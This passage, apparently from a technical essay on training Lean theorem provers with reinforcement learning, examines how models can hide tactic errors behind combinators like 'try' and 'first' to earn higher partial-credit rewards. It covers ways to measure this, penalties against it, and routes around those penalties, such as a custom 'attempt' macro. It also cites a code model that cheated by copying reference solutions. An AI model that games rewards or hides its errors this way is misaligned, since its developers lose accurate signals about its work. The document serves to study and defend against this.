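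For any one proof, Kim and Yun can find potentials that produce exactly their tactic scores by setting the last potential to 0 and working backwards. In the ten-tactic example, this gives the starting state a potential of 0.85 if the error is visible and 0.50 if it is masked. But both proofs start from the same state, the theorem with no tactics, and a state can have only one potential. The 1999 result therefore doesn't apply to these scores, and a model can gain by hiding an error. Kim and Yun present the argument as a way to understand their design and say that it gives no formal guarantee.

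A potential that depended only on the open goals would avoid this problem. A failed tactic inside `try` leaves the goals unchanged, so with γ equal to 1 its reward would be 0.

### Extra rewards for finished proofs

When Ji and colleagues trained Leanabell-Prover-V2, they gave extra rewards only to finished proofs, so hiding errors in a failed proof gained nothing. Besides the rewards for the number of tactics and for closing goals, they tested one for automation. Each tactic has a fixed value that depends on how much work it can do by itself. Tactics such as `ring` (for algebra), `simp` and `linarith` can replace many manual steps. The reward is the average value of the n tactics in the proof:

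$$R_{\text{automation}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

This could still encourage tactics that do nothing in finished proofs. Adding `try simp` where it changes nothing would raise the average if the value of `simp` is higher than the current average and the program counts the call.

Ji and colleagues tested each extra reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, which solved 63.1% of miniF2F before this training.

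| Reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With tactic count | 69.2% |
| With automation level | 68.0% |
| With change in goals | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the simple reward for success or failure. The extra rewards changed the result by three problems at most, and the paper gives no standard deviations, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Ji and colleagues concluded that the simple reward was enough and used it for their main models, along with a small reward for the correct output format. They still think detailed rewards deserve more research.

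This doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's results. Ji and colleagues dropped the groups in which every attempt failed, where graded rewards probably help most, and their extra rewards would not have distinguished between failures anyway.

Their model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and then writes a corrected version. In one example, it had to prove that a nonzero rational number y times an irrational number is irrational. Its first attempt gave a lemma a proof that y is nonzero as a real number, but the lemma needed a proof that y is nonzero as a rational number. Lean reported a type mismatch that showed both versions, and the model fixed the proof.

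If the model had put `try` before that step, Lean would have reported only an unsolved goal, leaving the model to work out the cause. One round of correction raised the Kimina-based model's score on miniF2F from 64.7% to 68.4%. A version based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B improved from 75.4% to 76.6%. When a model can use error messages to earn the reward for success, it has an incentive to keep its errors visible. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether their model became less likely to hide errors.

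Both teams used versions of Lean affected by the `apply?` bug (4.9.0 or a release candidate for it), and neither paper mentions checking the axioms. The risk is greatest for Ji and colleagues' second model, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had already produced false proofs through this bug on PutnamBench. The reward comparison used Kimina-Prover, and Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from a version of that model.

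### Has anyone seen suppression grow during training?

No published experiment seems to count masked errors while a Lean prover trains. Kim and Yun plot rewards, response length and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. Ji and colleagues plot similar measures, plus how often their model uses Lean's feedback. Neither team counts combinators, so their results can't show whether either model learned to hide more errors.

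Kim and Yun report that the average proof length stayed stable, and take this as evidence that the model didn't improve just by writing longer proofs. It is also some evidence against large amounts of padding. But `try` adds only one word to a line, so a model could hide many more errors without a visible change in length. The benchmark scores also show little about hidden errors, because they count only finished proofs, and a model could hide more errors in its failed proofs while its success rate rose.

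The provers already chained tactics with `<;>` before Kim and Yun trained them. In one STP-Lean proof that Kim and Yun print from before the training, `<;> assumption` appears nine times in a row at the end.

Code models offer a possible parallel, because programmers can also catch errors and continue, with Python's `try`/`except`, for example. The essay *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* argues that training against crashes and failed tests has taught models to write code that fails silently, such as by returning 0 after an error, but it offers no measurements. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, gives more direct evidence. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference solution, sometimes inside a `try`/`except` statement. The researchers blamed group standardisation, since the cheating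 programs were probably the only ones in their groups to earn a reward. They didn't report how often this happened, and the main trick was the copying. Partial credit could encourage hiding errors more directly. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives some credit to programs that run without crashing, which a program with a broad exception handler can earn without solving the problem. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found exception handling in only about 3% of its reference code, and the rates in model-written code were also low. But it didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training on test results makes exception handling more common.

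## Measuring suppression in a prover's output

Anyone who has saved the text of a prover's proofs, with Lean's log and verdict for each, can measure how often the prover hides errors, without retraining it. They also need the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, since logs can differ between versions.

### Counting combinators

The simplest measurement is the average number of combinators per proof, with separate figures for successes and failures. A program should count them in Lean's syntax tree, because a text search also finds the word `try` in comments. Hard theorems tend to produce both longer proofs and more failures, so comparing successful and failed attempts at the same theorem is fairer.

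A high combinator count doesn't show that a proof hides anything. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof by the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model that a small Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) never halts. The proof uses `try` four times and `<;>` five times, but it succeeded, so there was no failure to hide. A failed proof by STP-Lean, printed by Kim and Yun, also has nine combinators, all of them `<;>`, and they hide nothing either. But the version of `powers` with one `try` around the whole proof has a count of 1, and that `try` hides the only error that occurred.

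Many uses of `<;>` are just habit. Lean has a linter that warns when a semicolon would do the same job. Lean's documentation gives the example `apply id <;> trivial`, where `apply id` leaves only one goal.

Some combinators never run because an earlier tactic fails. The 2019 olympiad proof from Kim and Yun's trained model has four uses of `<;>` near the end. The printed script has no bullets, so Lean should stop when `omega` fails halfway through, before reaching any of the four combinators.

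### The removal test

A better method is to remove one combinator at a time, recheck the proof and compare the logs. This requires two edited copies of the script.

In the first copy, `skip` replaces the combinator and the tactics it controls. For `t <;> s`, it replaces only `s`. Using `skip` instead of deleting the text preserves line numbers and avoids an empty block, which would be a syntax error. This copy shows whether the combinator helped the proof.

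The second copy keeps the tactics but removes or replaces the combinators that catch their errors, so Lean reports those errors. `try t` and `repeat t` become `t`, and `any_goals t` becomes `all_goals t`. `first` needs a separate copy for each alternative. `<;>` and `all_goals` don't need a second copy because they don't hide errors by themselves.

The results sort each use of a combinator into one of three classes.

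| Class | With `skip` in its place | Without its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Working | more goals stay unproved | not needed |
| Inert | the same goals stay unproved | no new specific error, or the original proof succeeded anyway |
| Masking | the same goals stay unproved, and the original proof failed | a new specific error appears |

The comparison should treat goals that Lean closed with a placeholder as unproved. Otherwise, a failed bullet would look like progress.

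All three uses of `try` are masking in the version of `powers` with three `try` lines and no bullets. Replacing any of the lines with `skip` still leaves three unproved goals. Removing `try` from one line at a time reveals the unknown identifier in the first, the failed `linarith` in the second, and the type mismatch in the third.

Some uses don't fit into one class. In the theorem `bounds`, `first` proves two goals but also hides a failed `exact h` on the goal that stays open. It makes sense to classify this use as working and count the masked error separately. A `try simp` that rewrites a goal without closing it is also hard to classify, since the new goal may not be easier, so such uses are best listed separately.

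Repeated tactics can also mislead the test. The Turing machine proof ends with `(try aesop) <;> (try omega) <;> (try aesop)`, where `aesop` is a general proof-search tactic. If `aesop` closes the remaining goals, either copy can be replaced with `skip` and the other will still close them, so both look inert although the proof needs one of them. The tester can avoid this by working backwards through the script and leaving `skip` in place whenever it changes nothing. The last `aesop` then counts as inert and the first as working.

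### Nine steps that cannot run

STP-Lean's failed proof with nine combinators is an attempt at a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, called `imo_1960_p2` in miniF2F. A real number x satisfies

$$\frac{4x^2}{\left(1-\sqrt{1+2x}\right)^2} < 2x + 9$$

and the task is to show that x is at least −1/2 and less than 45/8. The model's script tries to prove the lower bound as `h_8` and the upper bound as `h_9`, then combines them:

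```lean
  exact ⟨h_8, h_9⟩
  <;> assumption
  <;> assumption
  -- seven more lines of "<;> assumption"
```

Kim and Yun trace the failure to the upper bound, where the script's `nlinarith` call fails. That call is inside the `by` block of the `have` line for `h_9`, so Lean logs the error, fills the gap with a placeholder and continues. `h_9` is then available as a hypothesis, and `exact` uses it to close the goal.

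The first `<;>` then runs `assumption` on every goal that `exact` left open. There are none, so `assumption` doesn't run, and the later `<;>`s have no goals either. If `exact` had failed, Lean would have stopped at the error before the first `assumption`. `exact` never succeeds with new goals left over, so the nine steps could not have run in either case.

The removal test gives the same result. When `skip` replaces each `assumption`, the log still contains the `nlinarith` failure and nothing new. All nine uses are inert, and the proof has no masked errors. The repetition looks more like a model stuck in a loop than an attempt to hide something. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) describe similar behaviour in *MathAdv*, a benchmark of 321 university-level problems. One of the four common failure patterns they found is a proof that repeats a command many times without changing what is left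 to prove.

If the model had written `try nlinarith` for the upper bound, the log would show an unsolved-goals error for x < 45/8 but would not mention `nlinarith`. Replacing `try nlinarith` with `skip` would leave the same goal open. Removing only the word `try` would bring back the `nlinarith` error. The added `try` would raise the number of combinators from nine to ten, and it would be the only one masking an error.

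### What Lean's linters detect

Lean's unreachable-tactic linter warns about any tactic that never ran. In the documentation's example, `trivial <;> done`, `trivial` closes the goal, so `done` never runs. Unreachable tactics often appear when a new version of `simp` closes a goal that once needed a second tactic. *unreachableTactic linter not suppressed by `#guard_msgs`* (Morrison, 2024) shows the warning "this tactic is never executed" for a similar proof, `rfl <;> simp`. The nine `assumption` steps are also unreachable.

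Mathlib has another linter for unused tactics, meaning tactics that ran but did nothing. It compares the goals before and after each tactic and warns if they are the same.

Neither linter is designed to find masked errors. If `try linarith` catches a failure, the unreachable-tactic linter doesn't warn, because `linarith` did run. The unused-tactic linter can detect that nothing changed, but its warning doesn't show whether the tactic failed or had nothing to do.

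The linters also miss some useless steps. In another successful proof that Zhang and colleagues print, the model used `have` to copy a series of known lemmas into the script, then used none of them. Each `have` changes the proof state by adding a hypothesis, so the unused-tactic linter doesn't flag it. The same script also has steps after `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about binary numbers, finishes the proof. The unreachable-tactic linter should catch those steps.

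*The unused tactic linter*, a page of Mathlib's documentation, lists other gaps. The linter ignores `conv`, a mode for rewriting part of an expression, and doesn't check tactics in a bracketed list after `<;>`. A `set_option ... in` line before a theorem also seems to silence it, which matters if a prover's scripts often begin with such a line.

A bigger problem is that people use linters to tidy working proofs rather than to study broken ones. In April 2025, Andrew Yang complained on the Lean community's forum that when a proof had an error, the unused-tactic linter flagged the line that caused it and the unreachable-tactic linter flagged every line after it. Another participant called this a regression in Lean 4.19.0, which suggests that earlier versions didn't give these warnings.

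Yang found the warnings distracting, but they could help with measurement, because the lines after an uncaught error often don't run and a failed tactic usually leaves its goal unchanged. Relying on them would be risky, though, since Lean's developers may remove them.

### Reading the proof-state records

The information behind these warnings is available directly in the info tree that Lean builds while running a script. The tree records the goals before and after each tactic. Lean normally keeps it when a combinator catches an error, so it still contains the record of the failed tactic even though the error message is lost.

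In the version of `powers` with three `try` lines, the record for `linarith` has the goal 3 < x² before and after. `linarith` either closes a goal or fails, so an unchanged goal means it failed. The same is true of `exact`, `omega`, `nlinarith` and `assumption`. `simp` normally fails if it can't simplify anything, so an unchanged goal usually means failure too. `skip` is an exception because it succeeds without changing the goal.

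When a tactic in a sequence inside `try` fails, the prover also undoes the earlier tactics in the sequence, but their records remain in its output. In `try (constructor; exact h)`, the record for `constructor` contains two new goals, but if `exact h` fails, the next tactic in the script starts from the original goal. A program can detect this by comparing the goals at the end of the sequence with those at the start of the next tactic.

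| What the records contain | What happened |
|---|---|
| no record of the tactic | it never ran |
| new goals, or fewer goals, and the next tactic starts from them | it worked |
| new goals, but the next tactic starts from the old ones | a combinator undid it |
| the same goals before and after | it failed, or it succeeded without changing anything |

The records show that an error occurred but not what it was. To find out whether `exact some_lemma h` failed because of an invented name or a wrong type, someone still has to remove the combinator that hides the error and rerun the proof.

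### The cost in extra Lean runs

Reading the records needs no extra runs, because a server such as Kimina Lean Server can return them with the result of the original check. The removal test needs up to two runs for each combinator, or more for a `first` with many alternatives.

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 theorems with four attempts at each, so one pass produced about 40,000 proofs. If each proof had three combinators and each combinator needed two runs, the full test would take 240,000 extra runs. Kimina Lean Server checked about 20 proofs a second in the benchmark on 64 processor cores. At that speed, checking the original proofs would take about 34 minutes, and the extra runs would take about 3.4 hours.

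That benchmark used finished proofs, and failed ones may take longer because tactics such as `nlinarith` can search for a long time before failing. If every extra run took the full 15 seconds that Kim and Yun allowed, the test would take almost 16 hours on the same 64 cores, compared with less than a day for the whole training run.

A developer can read the records for all proofs and use the removal test only on a random sample, to check the results and identify the hidden errors. A sample of 1,000 failed proofs would need about 6,000 runs, which would take five minutes at the benchmark speed. If 10% of failed proofs had a masking combinator, the sample would usually estimate that share to within two percentage points. The margin of error would be wider if many of the proofs were attempts at the same theorem.

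### What to track during training

Two numbers are especially useful. If F proofs failed and proof i has m_i masked errors on goals that stayed open, the number of masked errors per failed proof is

$$M = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} m_i$$

This leaves out errors on goals that the script later closed, because a fallback that works shouldn't count against the model. The other number is the share of failed proofs whose logs contain only unsolved-goals errors:

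$$U = \frac{\text{failed proofs with only unsolved-goals errors}}{F}$$

A developer can measure both at regular intervals on a fixed set of theorems. As the model improves, it will solve the easier theorems and its failures will come from harder ones, so it helps to calculate separate figures for the theorems it fails to prove throughout training.

U can rise because a model is getting better. Yuan and colleagues gave two models Lean's error messages and let them revise their proofs over up to three rounds. Revision was most effective at fixing local mistakes, such as syntax errors, and the remaining failures often shifted to unresolved goals, wrongly applied theorems and type mismatches. If a model learned to avoid local mistakes during training, its failures might shift in the same way without it hiding any errors.

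M helps to distinguish this from suppression.

| Masked errors per failed proof (M) | Share with only unsolved goals (U) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | the model hides more errors with `try` or similar combinators |
| stays level | rises | the model makes fewer specific errors or stops earlier |
| rises | stays level | the model uses more fallbacks in `first`, and Lean still logs the last error |

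M can also rise because proofs get longer and contain more tactics that can fail. Dividing the masked errors by the number of tactics that ran would show whether this is the reason.

To judge whether the numbers are high, a developer needs a comparison with human proofs. Mathlib is the obvious source, but its proofs all work, so they don't provide M or U directly. One solution is to have a program replace one lemma name in each proof with an invented name and check the proof again. The developer then knows what is wrong with each proof and can see whether Lean reports the unknown name or only an unsolved goal. This gives values of M and U for human-written scripts.

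Making the same change to the prover's own finished proofs gives a fair comparison. Suppose Lean reports only unsolved goals for 3% of the broken Mathlib proofs and 15% of the prover's. The prover's style would then hide this type of error five times as often. These percentages are illustrative, as nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or even a count of combinators in Mathlib. Repeating the test during training would show whether the gap grows. The test can't replace the measurements on real failures, because a model may write differently when it doesn't know how to prove a theorem.

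Mathlib is also much tidier than most human work. In *pointless tactic linter* (March 2024), Testa proposed a linter for tactics that change nothing and began removing such tactics from the library. A model's proofs will therefore probably contain more of these tactics than Mathlib does, but so would a mathematician's first draft.

### Published error breakdowns

Researchers sometimes publish breakdowns of the errors in failed proofs, which give a rough idea of scale. Zhang and colleagues sorted 181,958 errors from their 2025 tests on computer science problems into five types. They tested o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and five specialised provers, including both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

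| Type of error | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, such as an invented lemma or an unrelated theorem | 67.3% | 122,404 |
| Misuse of a tactic | 23.2% | 42,247 |
| Giving up with `sorry` | 4.9% | 8,871 |
| Type mismatch | 4.5% | 8,136 |
| Other | 0.2% | 300 |

The models made about 59,500 attempts, so there were roughly three errors per attempt. Because the table counts errors rather than proofs, a script with ten errors counts ten times as much as a script with one. The table also has no category for unsolved goals. In one example, a version of Kimina-Prover renamed a function and ended with an unsolved goal, and the researchers listed this under hallucination.

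Suppression distorts this kind of breakdown because it removes some types of error more often than others. If the models had put `try` before half of the misused tactics and changed nothing else, about 21,000 errors would disappear from the table. Ignoring any new unsolved-goals errors, the share for tactic misuse would fall to 13% and the share for hallucination would rise to 76%, even though the models had invented no more lemmas. `first` can also distort the figures, depending on which alternative comes last.

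Hidden errors also make it harder to compare models. Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter provers often invented theorems and tactics, while the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model did so much less. They credit its larger base model, which is plausible. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2's Turing machine proof uses `try` four times, and if the model writes failed proofs the same way, some of its invented names may never reach the log. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the difference this explains.

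Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reading the scripts themselves. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *LeanCat*, did this for failed proofs in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and found five main kinds of failure:

- a wrong mathematical strategy
- invalid Lean code
- invented names
- avoiding the lemmas that the proof needed
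- changing the meaning of the statement so that it became easy to prove

Someone reading a script can spot an invented lemma inside `try` even if the error isn't in the log. But Xu and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure was, and neither do Yuan and colleagues for their four patterns. Reading also takes too long for the tens of thousands of proofs in a training run. The removal test could provide these counts by adding the hidden errors, sorted by type, to the errors in the log.

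## Penalising the patterns

If hiding errors can raise a model's reward, a developer can subtract something from the score of a script that uses `try` or `first`, or reject the script altogether. No published experiment seems to have trained a Lean prover with such a penalty, so the arguments rest on arithmetic and on the rules people already use in benchmarks and competitions. With a binary reward like that of Zhang and colleagues, hiding errors doesn't raise the reward, so no penalty is needed.

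### Five kinds of penalty

In this table, R is the score before the penalty and R′ the score after it. The developer chooses the sizes b, c and λ.

| Penalty | Formula | Proofs it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a listed tactic | R′ = b if the script contains the tactic, otherwise R | usually all |
| Charge per combinator | R′ = R − cK, for K combinators | all, or failed ones only |
| Charge for masking | R′ = R − cH, for H combinators that mask an error | failed ones only |
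| Charge for inert tactics | R′ = R − cI, for I inert tactics | all |
| Pressure on length or time | R′ = R − λT, for T tokens, tactics or seconds | usually successful ones only |

The penalty for masking relies on the removal test, under which a combinator in a finished proof never counts as masking. It makes sense to limit the penalty for inert tactics to those that never ran or that succeeded without changing anything. Otherwise a failed tactic inside `try` would incur two penalties. A length penalty suits only successful proofs, because among failed scripts it would favour those that give up immediately.

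### A finished proof and a failed one

The following theorem has twelve cases, one for each month. It ignores leap years.

```lean
inductive Month
  | jan | feb | mar | apr | may | jun
  | jul | aug | sep | oct | nov | dec

def days : Month → Nat
  | .feb => 28
  | .apr | .jun | .sep | .nov => 30
  | _ => 31

theorem month_length (m : Month) :
    days m = 30 ∨ days m = 31 ∨ m = .feb := by
  cases m <;>
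  first
    | exact Or.inl rfl
    | exact Or.inr (Or.inl rfl)
    | exact Or.inr (Or.inr rfl)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and each alternative proves one part of the claim. The first works for the four months with 30 days, the second for the seven with 31, and the third for February. The `first` combinator catches nine errors, one for each 31-day month and two for February. The script needs all three alternatives, and the proof is complete.

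The failed script is the version of `powers` with three `try` lines and no bullets. It masks three errors and scores −0.1 under the error count, while the plain version scores −0.3. The table shows the scores of all three scripts if a banned script scores −1, each penalty is 0.1, and the length penalty is 0.01 per tactic, not counting combinators.

| Penalty | `month_length`, finished | `powers` with `try` | `powers`, plain |
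|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Ban on `first` | −1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Ban on `try` | 1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Per combinator, all proofs | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Per combinator, failed proofs | 1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Per caught error, all proofs | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Per masking combinator | 1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Per inert tactic | 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Per tactic | 0.96 | −0.14 | −0.34 |

The ban on `first` rejects a correct proof and doesn't penalise the failed one. The penalty per caught error is nearly as bad, since it takes 0.9 off the finished proof's reward. A developer could accidentally introduce this penalty by counting failed tactics in the proof-state records without checking whether a later alternative closed the goal.

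The penalty for inert tactics is meant to discourage padding, so it affects neither script. It would deduct 0.9 from STP-Lean's failed olympiad proof for nine `assumption` steps that could not run, although they hid no errors. It would also penalise a finished proof that lists a lemma's old and new names in a `first`, because the second alternative never runs.

Penalising length favours combinators. If the model wrote a separate line for each month, the proof would have 13 tactics instead of four and score 0.87 instead of 0.96.

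### Bans that protect the verdict

Benchmarks and tools already ban many tactics but rarely ban combinators. Most of these bans exist to stop an incomplete proof from passing as complete.

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 theorems from applied mathematics textbooks. Its prompt for whole proofs forbids `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe` and `opaque`, along with search commands such as `apply?`, `exact?` and `simp?`. For provers that work in several steps, it also rejects any submitted proof that contains `sorry`, `sorryAx`, `admit`, `axiom`, `exact?` or `apply?`. Neither list includes `try`, `first` or `any_goals`. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, but users can switch the ban off.

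Other systems also rule out `native_decide`, which makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler. In *h1* (2026), a model summarises a prover's earlier attempts. If the prover presented `sorry`, `sorryAx`, `native_decide` or a new axiom as a finished proof, the summary must record that this did not work, so that the prover doesn't try it again. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) bans `axiom` and `native_decide`. It also keeps only the body of the main proof from each script, takes the imports and settings from the original problem, and drops any other top-level declarations.

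*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, shows how many successful proofs a ban on `native_decide` can remove. It audits 635 published proofs from two provers. All 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed under the strictest set of axioms, as did 186 of the 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. The other eleven were exactly the ones that used `native_decide`, so the ban would remove 5.6% of Kimina's successes. Whether that is a real loss depends on whether one trusts the compiler.

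A list of banned words can miss incomplete proofs. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to improve working Lean proofs. One of the competition's libraries switches off Lean's warning about `sorry`. A script in that library can use the command `stop` to leave a proof incomplete without containing the word `sorry`, so Cheng turned the warning back on for every check.

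Vamshi and Yang print a false proof in which a series of `try` blocks ends with `apply?`. Their axiom check caught it. A penalty on `try` would have targeted the wrong part of the script, because `apply?` left the gap.

### Rules about style

Some prompts restrict the same tactics for a different reason. *IndiMathBench* (2025) tells models not to default to `native_decide` on counting problems, but to solve them logically, step by step. The prompt in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026), however, recommends `decide` or `native_decide` for statements about finite types. It also tells the model to stop once all goals are solved, which is a rule against inert tactics.

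*DreamProver* (2026) asks for proof outlines without nested `have` statements, and *Hilbert* (2025) asks for subgoals that one to three basic tactics can prove. Mathematicians have similar conventions. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), Lean's reference manual recommends using automation that relies on a global set of lemmas only where it closes the goal, because that set may change as the library grows.

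A model can ignore these requests. Cheng put advice about Lean in models' prompts and found that the models rarely acted on it. Programs that applied rewriting rules directly were more reliable.

Lean Refactor Arena, the competition Cheng entered, scores proofs on style. Each problem comes with a working proof. The score is the average of three percentages: the reduction in tokens, the reduction in heartbeats (Lean's measure of computing work), and the share of listed Lean versions that accept the new proof. The original proof scores 33.33, because it has no reductions and works in every listed version. Cheng's entry scored 86.31, with 77% fewer tokens and 82% fewer heartbeats.

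Not all of those savings made the proofs easier to read. One of Cheng's rules replaces named parts of a hypothesis with paths such as `t.2.1`, because the competition's counter treats the whole path as one token. The organisers expected some tricks of this kind, so they strip out comments and blank lines before counting.

*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the program that won the competition's open-source track. The program keeps a new proof only if it improves the score and Lean accepts it in every required version. Optimising for style loses no theorems in this setting, because the program can always keep the original proof. A model in training has no original proof to fall back on, so the same pressure could reduce the number of theorems it proves. Developers can see this trade-off by reporting each measure separately, as *Lean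 Refactor* (2026) does for length, compilation time and compatibility.

### What speaks for a penalty

Penalties take little compute because a program can count combinators in the syntax tree and find most masked errors in the proof-state records from the original check. Unlike the removal test, they need no extra Lean runs.

Penalising these patterns can also lead to proofs that fail where the fault is. In the example, changing the length of September to 29 days makes the theorem false. With `first`, Lean reports an error at the last alternative, where it fails to match September with February. With a separate line for each month, Lean reports the error at September's line and shows that 29 is not 30. This helps anyone repairing the proof, including a model that reads Lean's messages and tries again.

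Proofs without these combinators are also easier to turn into training data. *LeanTree* splits existing proofs into single steps and lists `try` and `any_goals` among the features that make this harder, because the goals they affect are known only when the script runs.

### How large the charge must be

A penalty removes the incentive to hide an error only if it matches what the model gains by hiding it. For one hidden error, that gain can be 0.1 under the error count, up to 0.20 for an invented lemma under the weights used earlier, and 0.35 in the ten-tactic example based on Kim and Yun's scores.

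But one combinator can remove several errors from the log. The table shows the penalty per masking combinator that would give each version of `powers` the same score as the plain version.

| Version | Masking combinators | Charge needed, error count | Charge needed, weighted types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try` in each bullet | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| `try` without bullets | 3 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| One `try` around the proof | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

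No single penalty fits all three. A penalty of 0.40 would cover the worst case under the weighted rule, but the version with three `try` lines would then score −1.25, compared with −0.45 for the plain version. Longer proofs need larger penalties, because wrapping a plain script that logs n errors in one `try` raises its score by 0.1 × (n − 1) under the error count. For a proof with ten failed bullets, the gain is 0.9.

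Group standardisation makes the size of the penalty even more important. In the earlier group of four failures, three plain attempts scored −0.3 and one that hid its errors scored −0.1. The table shows the effect of penalising that one attempt.

| Total charge | Score of the suppressed attempt | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +1.73 |
| 0.19 | −0.29 | +1.73 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.21 | −0.31 | −1.73 |

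A penalty that cancels 95% of the gain therefore has no effect in this group, and one that is 5% too high discourages the attempt as strongly as having no penalty would encourage it. To set the penalty exactly, the developer would need to know which errors Lean would have logged without the combinators. Finding out takes a second run of Lean, so the penalty would no longer be quick to compute.

Penalties for running time have a related problem. Cheng found that even heartbeat readings vary from one run to the next, and kept a change only if the saving exceeded that variation. If the attempts in a group are otherwise equal, group standardisation could turn this noise into large advantages.

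### What a charge costs in proofs

Experienced Lean users often write `first` and `<;>`, so penalising every use would train a model to avoid good practice. The usual solution is to penalise only failed proofs, so `month_length` keeps its full reward of 1.

Penalising combinators only in failed proofs helps less than it seems to, because a model doesn't know in advance whether its fallbacks will work. Suppose scripts with fallbacks prove 50% of a set of theorems, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the penalty for the combinators in each script totals 0.2. If the penalty applies only to failed proofs, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so a plain style that proves 41% of the theorems would score higher. Applying the penalty only to successful proofs gives the same average. Applying it to all proofs lowers the average to 0.30, and a plain style would then score higher by proving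 just 31%. Penalising only masking does less harm, but it still penalises honest fallbacks that fail.

With group standardisation, making the penalty smaller may not reduce this drawback. If four attempts all prove an easy theorem and one of them loses 0.2 for using `first`, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the last attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. A penalty of 0.002 gives almost the same advantage. On a hard theorem, a single success among 32 attempts still gets about +5.6 after the penalty, if the failures all score the same. The model would therefore learn to avoid fallbacks mainly on easy theorems, where it doesn't need them, and might carry the habit over to hard ones.

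Charging only failed proofs removes this particular problem. So does dropping every group in which all attempts succeed, as Ji and colleagues did.

### Other ways to get a short log

A model can also move to a form that isn't on the list. If a developer charges for `try`, the model can write `first | t | skip` or use `repeat` instead. If all the standard combinators are on the list, a script can define a new one:

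```lean
macro "attempt " t:tacticSeq : tactic =>
  `(tactic| first | ($t) | skip)
```

After this line, `attempt` works like `try`. Such a workaround can arise without anyone planning it, because training favours any variant that happens to avoid the penalty. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they blocked a pattern that a model had exploited.

Developers can close most of these routes. Lean expands macros before running them, so a program that counts combinators after expansion will find the `first` inside `attempt` and the `try` inside built-in tactics such as `exists`. Lean Refactor Arena rejects scripts that define new syntax or auxiliary declarations. *Goedel-Architect* gets much the same result by keeping only the body of the proof.

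Broad automation is harder to deal with. `cases m <;> simp [days]` should prove `month_length` without `first`, and most people would prefer it. But when a search tactic such as `aesop` fails, the log contains only one error, even though the tactic may have tried many steps. A penalty on combinators would push a model towards such calls, and banning those calls as well would rule out far too many proofs.

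A model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out the steps that might fail. This attempt at `powers` consists of a single tactic:

```lean
theorem powers (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2) :
    3 < x^2 ∧ x^2 < 5 ∧ x^3 < 9 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
```

It contains no combinators, masked errors or inert tactics, so its only penalty is 0.01 for length. Under the error count, it scores −0.1, the same as `skip` on its own. That is 0.2 more than the plain version, which at least includes an attempt to prove each part.

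## Rewriting proofs and messages before scoring

To normalise a failed proof, the training program rewrites the proof or its error log into a standard form and scores the result, so that two proofs with the same faults get the same score. This removes what a model gains by hiding errors, whereas penalties are meant to offset that gain.

### A property to test

A developer can state the aim as a property and test it: wrapping a failing tactic in `try` must not change a failed proof's score. If p is a failed proof and p′ is a copy with `try` around one or more failing tactics, then

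$$R(p') = R(p)$$

as long as p′ also fails and proves the same goals as p.

The condition is there because `try` sometimes helps. It lets Lean continue after a failure, and a higher score is fair if a later line then closes a goal that Lean would otherwise never have reached.

A weaker property, R(p′) ≤ R(p), would remove the incentive to hide errors. But a reward could satisfy it by penalising every fallback that fails, which is the main drawback of penalties. The scores should also match exactly, because group standardisation can turn a tiny difference between failures into a large advantage.

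The proof below fails, but it makes some progress.

```lean
theorem mixed (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2) :
    x < 3 ∧ x^2 < 5 ∧ x^3 < 9 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · exact cube_lt_nine h
```

`linarith` proves x < 3 but fails on x² < 5, and the lemma `cube_lt_nine` doesn't exist. Lean logs both errors. A suppressed twin uses `try` in place of the last two bullets:

```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
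  · linarith
  try linarith
  try exact cube_lt_nine h
```

The twin also proves only x < 3, but its log contains one unsolved-goals error listing both x² < 5 and x³ < 9. A reward of −0.1 per error gives the plain proof −0.2 and the twin −0.1, so this reward fails the test.

A third version puts one `try` around the whole plain proof. It also scores −0.1, although Lean undoes even the proof of x < 3. It proves less than the plain version, so it should not score higher.

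### Removing the combinators

The most direct method is to remove the combinators and run Lean again:

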